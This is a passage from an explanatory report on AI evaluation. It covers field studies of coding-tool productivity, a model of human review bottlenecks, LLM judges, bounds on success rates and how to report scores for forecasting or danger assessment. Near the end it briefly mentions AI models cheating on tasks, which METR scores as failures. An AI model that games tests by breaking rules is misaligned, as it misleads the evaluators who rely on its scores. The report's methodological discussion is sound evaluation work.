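| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose moderately overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four.

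The fall from 2.8 to 1.3 does not mean that over half of the extra code was unacceptable. Demirer and colleagues explain it by human bottlenecks. Somebody has to review the code, combine it with other changes and decide when to release it, and extra code is a poor substitute for that effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that neither input could replace the other at all. In a simplified version of their model with one stage and equal weights,

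output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

If human effort stays the same, doubling the amount of code raises output by 21%, and even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. This limit applies even to flawless code, so a small rise in releases is weak evidence about the quality of the models' work.

Output also depends on how many people adopt the tools, how long they have used them and whether customers want more software. At the company that He and colleagues studied, adoption was associated with a jump of about 12%, and the estimated gain reached a factor of two only after nine months of use. Measuring the effect in the first month would have given a much lower figure for the same models.

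Field data are therefore better for checking a forecast of economic effects than for correcting a benchmark. A forecaster who predicts that releases will double because pass rates have doubled needs to know that an increase in code leads to a smaller increase in releases. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model's code is acceptable still needs people to read some of it.

### Cheaper judges and more realistic tests

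In *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, El Filali and Bedar (2026) describe expert review as the best form of human evaluation but too slow and costly for continuous use. They say developers mainly use it to calibrate cheaper measures. An LLM judge is the obvious candidate for a cheaper measure, since it can grade every attempt while people check a sample.

The sample is essential because judges vary so much. OpenAI's grader for GDPval came close to matching the experts, whereas two of the LLM judges of Olympiad proofs were far too generous. Evaluators should also validate a judge again when the models change, particularly if developers have trained the new models against similar judges. They should report *J* as well as agreement, since a judge that rejects everything can have high agreement but always has a *J* of zero.

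Evaluators can also build messier tasks that are still scored automatically. This reduces the selection gap directly, but it takes a lot of labour. The tasks in FrontierCode took maintainers over 6,000 hours in total, though they can be reused to test each new model with little extra labour. The tasks still have to be automatically gradable, and their advantage over a tidier benchmark may not last once developers train on similar tasks.

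Open-ended trials, such as the experiment with two NeurIPS questions, come closest to real work, but they cost so much in computing and expert time that evaluators can run only a few. If all of *n* independent attempts fail, the highest success rate that is compatible with the result at the 95% level is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*):

| Attempts, all failed | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
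| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |

Two rejections are therefore compatible with a fairly high success rate. The reviewers also described faults serious enough to make such a rate unlikely, but no formula converts their comments into a pass rate.

Human grading may become a smaller share of an evaluation's cost. On Epoch AI's podcast, Adamczewski said that paying people to grade made little sense when benchmarks had a thousand short questions, but could make sense for a single piece of work that cost tens of thousands of dollars to produce. Greg Burnham, who leads the organisation's benchmarking team, suggested using existing review systems, such as writing competitions and academic peer review. He gave Google's entry to the International Mathematical Olympiad as an example to follow, because it was marked by the same process as the students' solutions. He was less convinced by LLM judges on loosely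 defined questions of quality.

Existing review systems have limited capacity, though, and some academic fields already lack reviewers. Burnham also suggested repeating case studies every few months, including on work that models clearly cannot do yet. By starting with failures, evaluators can establish a reliable method before the first success and see roughly when models became able to do the work.

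### Which error matters

The best way to report a score depends on how the reader will use it. Someone forecasting how much work AI will take over needs a central estimate, since errors in either direction lead to bad plans. In the worked example, the central estimate is 40% for the gradable tasks and, once people have reviewed some of the other tasks, 28% for all the target work. An employer who wants to use a model's work without checking it cares more about the lower end of the interval. Kwa notes that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates above 98%.

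Assessing danger calls for an upper bound on a model's capability. El Filali and Bedar distinguish evaluation from risk assessment, which identifies possible harms and decides how much risk is acceptable. They quote a definition of evaluation as a test that gives early warning before a model reaches a dangerous capability. A test that understates what the model can do gives that warning too late.

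Standard decision theory gives a rough rule for combining these interests. If the harm from an error grows in proportion to its size, and underestimating by a point is *k* times as bad as overestimating by a point, the best single figure is the one with a *k*/(*k* + 1) chance of being at least as high as the true value. If both errors are equally bad, that is the median, or 40% in the worked example. It rises to the 90th percentile, about 46%, if underestimates are nine times as bad, and to about 51% if they are 99 times as bad. These figures cover only sampling error, and an assessment of danger must also allow for everything the sample did not include.

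The uncorrected automatic score was too high in METR's studies, but it is not a safe upper bound because the true success rate can be higher still. A check that rejects valid solutions can score a strong model below its true rate, and a model may do better at work outside the benchmark. In the worked example, the automatic score was 70%, but if only 40% of the target work is gradable and nothing is known about the rest, the true overall rate could be as high as 80%.

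Test conditions and scoring rules can also cause evaluators to underestimate a model's ability. For example, the first complete solution on ProgramBench came from GPT-5.5 with its reasoning effort set above the default. METR normally counts successful cheating as failure, but someone worried about what GPT-5.6 Sol could achieve by breaking rules would want to look closely at those cases.

The standard of acceptable work also varies with the task. A maintainer may refuse code that works but is badly documented, while an attacker's code only has to work once. Subtracting METR's 24-point gap from a score on hacking tasks would therefore count usable attacks as failures. Attackers may also be able to try repeatedly. A model that succeeds in 10% of independent attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten.

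Anyone assessing a model's danger should ask reviewers whether its work would serve the harmful purpose, examine its failures for near misses, and give it generous budgets, tools and repeated attempts. If nobody has tested an important part of the work, the upper bound for that part should be 100%, even if that seems implausible. Evaluators would help readers by publishing the counts behind their scores, including how many passes and failures people reviewed and how many of each they accepted.
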